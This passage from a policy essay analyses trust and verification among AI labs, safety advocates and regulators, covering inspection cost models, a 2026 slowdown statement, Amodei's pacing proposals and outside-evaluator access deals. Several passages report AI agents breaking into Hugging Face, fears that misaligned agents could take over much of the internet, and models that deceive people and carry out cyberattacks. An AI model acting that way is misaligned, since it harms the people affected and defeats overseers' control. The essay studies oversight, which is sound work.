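| 77% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 2.85 | 1 |

Distrust is now best when *q* is below 33%, trust when it is above 90%, and checking in between. Two people who put the lab's chance of keeping its word at 40% and 85% disagree about its character, but both should want an inspection.

Real inspections miss some broken promises. If a check misses 30% of them, its average cost rises to 1 + 3(1 − *q*), and checking is the best choice only when *q* is between about 67% and 86%. If it misses half, the range shrinks to between 75% and 80%, so a regulator with a poor inspector would do about as well deciding without one.

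The harm from misplaced trust matters too. If it is 1,000 instead of 10, trust beats a perfect check only when *q* is above 99.9%. Someone who thinks a broken promise could kill everyone will want to inspect a lab that someone else would trust, even if they agree on how trustworthy its leaders are.

Suspicion can also change *q*. A lab has less reason to keep an expensive promise if its critics will call it dishonest whatever it does. Suppose suspicion lowers *q* from 80% to 60%. The calculated loss from distrust then falls from 2.4 to 1.8, because fewer honest labs are wronged. But more labs are breaking their promises, and if a broken promise leads to a disaster, the people who expected it will suffer as much as anyone. The calculation misses this because it assumes that a broken promise does no harm to someone who expected it. Inspection probably has the opposite effect on *q*, since a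 lab that expects inspectors has more to lose by cheating.

### Whether suspicion makes enemies

Richard Ngo warned safety advocates in 2024 that they looked power-hungry themselves, two years before he accused the rationalist community of being too charitable. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he called the safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whether or not its members want power for its own sake. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, prefer to hire and fund people who share their fears, and keep some research secret.

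Outsiders can't easily tell whether someone does these things from fear of catastrophe or from ambition. Ngo thinks they therefore judge a proposal by its effect on the balance of power, and he considers this a useful habit because people often invent their justifications afterwards. He gives the accelerationist movement that grew up around open-source AI as one example of the resulting backlash.

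Ngo thought the mindset behind safety proposals made this worse. People who believe they have to ensure that AI goes well try to control anyone who might spoil their plan. When this provokes resistance, they become more worried and seek more control. He advised them to leave perhaps a fifth of the problem to others. For example, someone who mainly fears the big labs should mostly ignore open-source AI, because trying to cover the last few dangers would make a disproportionate number of enemies. He also recommended informing the public and supporting competent officials, even those not yet worried about AI.

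Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote this, and one reader complained that he had said little about his employer's pursuit of power. He had written that society already expected companies to pursue power, which is true but doesn't make them less dangerous.

In the comments, he claimed that safety advocates' hostility to open-source AI was perhaps the biggest reason effective accelerationism had turned from a group of anonymous Twitter users into an organised political force. He had seen flags on which accelerationists dared the government to "come and take" their computer chips, and had met principled libertarians who joined that side because of California's SB 1047. When a reader asked for more evidence, he said he could not think of any he could show, and that his impression came from knowing people on both sides.

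Mike Levine made the opposing case on the EA Forum, in reply to someone who blamed the safety movement for starting the conflict. He said that this treats an unregulated industry as the natural order and any attempt at oversight as an act of aggression. He argued that companies with money at stake and people who dislike all regulation were always going to resist, though the movement's search for influence may have led them to organise.

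The history of cryptocurrency supports Levine, since it shows that an industry evidently doesn't need to face a hostile mass movement before it starts spending money on politics. Cryptocurrency investors built a feared super PAC, Fairshake, although Leicht notes that hardly anyone outside the industry cared much about cryptocurrency. Ngo's explanation fits the libertarians better, since they had no business to protect. A later reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* argued that Ngo had underestimated a different problem, which is that an issue that gets enough attention in American politics to produce a law will probably also divide the parties, however tactfully its supporters behave.

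If Leicht is right that David Sacks attacked safety advocates because it was politically safe, better manners alone wouldn't have protected them. But Leicht thought both sides would lose from a longer fight, and in autumn 2025 he urged them to make a deal in which Congress would regulate frontier safety and override state AI laws. He warned safety advocates that if they drove Sacks and his allies out of the White House, populists who understood the technology less would probably replace them. He also thought that if both sides spent heavily on the midterms, their efforts would mostly cancel out.

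Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued that such a deal would mean abandoning everyone who worried about AI's effects on jobs and children. Its author, Shakeel Hashim, thought the deal would confirm the suspicion that safety advocates were conniving with industry. He expected that nobody would want to be their ally next time. He preferred a narrower deal, in which federal safety rules would override only state rules on the same subject.

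Some of the two sides' midterm spending canceled out, as Leicht predicted, but the safety side also helped elect two candidates who had written state AI laws. Hashim's objection is stronger, because a group that breaks with its allies to win over an opponent may find that neither trusts it.

### What safety teams can buy from a lab

Researchers who refuse to work with the labs out of suspicion also give up computing power and access to the best models. Leo Gao made this point to Thane Ruthenis. Gao accepted much of Ruthenis's description of labs as power-maximisers, but said that people on both sides could still gain by giving up things they didn't value much.

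His argument depends on the difference between giving up chips and giving up time. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's research speed grows with the square root of its computing power. Giving 5% of its chips to a safety team would then slow the lab by about 2.5%, or around five days in six months. A safety review that held up a release for a month would delay the lab about six times as long. The safety team would much rather have the chips than nothing, and the lab would hardly miss them.

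The lab also gets good publicity, but Gao doesn't mind. He wrote that a company that only wanted publicity would use AI to help cute puppies. He thinks solving an important safety problem would be worth making the researcher's employer look slightly better, but only if the research is good and the researcher has firm opinions that social pressure won't easily change. She can disagree with the company and doesn't have to say anything untrue on its behalf.

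The critic who saw this as cheap publicity pointed to the Superalignment team, which didn't get its computing power when the amount was large enough to matter. Gao repeated that a trade can benefit both sides without slowing anything down.

Each is right about a different goal. A researcher who discovers how to catch a deceptive model helps regulators and other labs, even if her employer gave up only five days for the work. But if she finds that the next model is dangerous, she will have to ask for a delay, which Gao says the people building models hate. Scott Alexander's 2022 case for an alliance with the labs has the same weakness. A researcher is also safer with chips she can use today than with a promise of chips over four years, because she has to trust the lab only until the end of the week.

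### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees of competing labs published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's chief scientist and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement.

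The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted a slowdown to be possible if it became necessary, but they weren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

The timing fits the idea that a real incident persuaded the companies. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and told a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the signatures are weak evidence of sincerity, because the companies gave up almost nothing by signing.

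The request is better evidence of a race, because the signatories wanted a way to make everyone slow down together, while an employee who thought her own company was the only problem would have asked it to stop. Gao, who also signed, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down".

### Amodei's essay

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that the labs had to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

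He proposed three steps. First, each lab would admit outside evaluators and give them access similar to its employees'. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did, but not to slowing down alone.

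Amodei presented this as a response to new evidence. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models could now deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

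A conflict theorist will notice what Anthropic stood to gain. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had already filed confidential papers for its stock market listing. A company near the front also benefits if everybody slows down together. Ojha gives the best reply in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, which is that Amodei was already making similar arguments for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead. This is good evidence that he didn't invent his fears to protect Anthropic's lead. It is weaker evidence about his motives for recommending a slowdown, which he began to do only once Anthropic was one of the leaders. That was also when the models became dangerous enough to frighten him, so the timing fits both self-interest and sincere fear.

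Amodei's policy proposals had also become stricter. In June, according to The Decoder, he called for compulsory outside tests and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. In 2024 Anthropic had asked California to drop a new agency from SB 1047. If Amodei always believed what suited his company, he should have become less willing to accept such an agency, unless he now expected it to keep out competitors.

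The race between labs explains more of the plan than either greed or a change of mind. Amodei wrote that coordination would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A lab that waited alone couldn't count on keeping that advantage. His rivals Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, as players in a race might, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators.

Governments were less keen. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. It had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Later that month the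 American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

### What happened to the promise of access

The promise to admit evaluators is the easiest part of the plan to test. Both labs had cooperated to some extent before anyone pressed them very hard. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could study the risk from AI agents working inside the companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

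Permanent access was harder. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The labs feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

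Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Six METR employees got company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors, although customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can insist on redactions in a few narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

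Anthropic gives newer evaluators less freedom to publish, in effect checking them before it trusts them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, still needs approval to publish, and Anthropic said it would consider giving it more freedom after the current review.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, which is less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for this kind of work and that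 it expected to deepen the relationships.

What Apollo can publish about OpenAI depends on the details of their terms. OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

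Pressure probably helped produce these agreements. OpenAI was facing a lawsuit from California, whose attorney general counted 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The company also linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. But journalists and prosecutors can't inspect a model themselves. METR could, partly because the labs had let it practise earlier, when the labs were under less pressure.

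Neither pressure nor cooperation has yet got the labs to agree on a slower pace. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei was proposing a law to limit how fast the labs could automate AI research.

### Measures that work whatever the motive

An outside audit can catch a lab's lies, self-deception and honest mistakes. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Independence is the hardest to secure while labs choose their own evaluators, because simply acting for a client can bias people's private estimates, as Moore and colleagues found. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning evaluators to labs and paying the evaluators from a common fund.

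Auditors also need control over the tone of their reports. When outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report, though the researchers said their main conclusions survived, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting. The article also reports that over 200 researchers have signed a letter calling for independent reviews and protection from retaliation.

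Whistleblowers can reveal what a lab hides from its auditors. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem, The Hill reported. Six remained anonymous. The group asked for an anonymous way to warn regulators and the public, an end to agreements that prohibit criticism, and a promise not to retaliate, according to Engadget.

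Whistleblower protection works best against deliberate deception, because somebody inside probably knows the truth. It helps less against motivated reasoning. If everyone who disagreed has already left, the remaining employees will see nothing to report, and only an outsider is likely to notice the problem. Whistleblowers also need to reach someone who can understand the warning and has the power to act on it.

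A binding law can end a race even between people who distrust each other, because it reduces what a lab gains by cutting corners. But the penalty has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a lab would gain $1 billion by skipping a required delay. If inspectors have a 20% chance of catching it, the fine must exceed $5 billion. If they have an 80% chance, the fine only needs to exceed $1.25 billion. Good audits therefore make a law easier to enforce, and the threat of a fine gives a lab a reason to take its auditors seriously.

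The law must also say clearly what counts as cheating, or a lab can sincerely decide that it has complied. Amodei's November proposals include compulsory risk reports and audits. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports them but doubts that anyone can define a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another that guides its decisions. He wants to know who decides whether a report is good enough, and what happens to a lab whose report isn't.

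Even a well-written law applies only where a government can enforce it. Congress could make every American lab wait, but the labs' leaders could still point to a rival in China.
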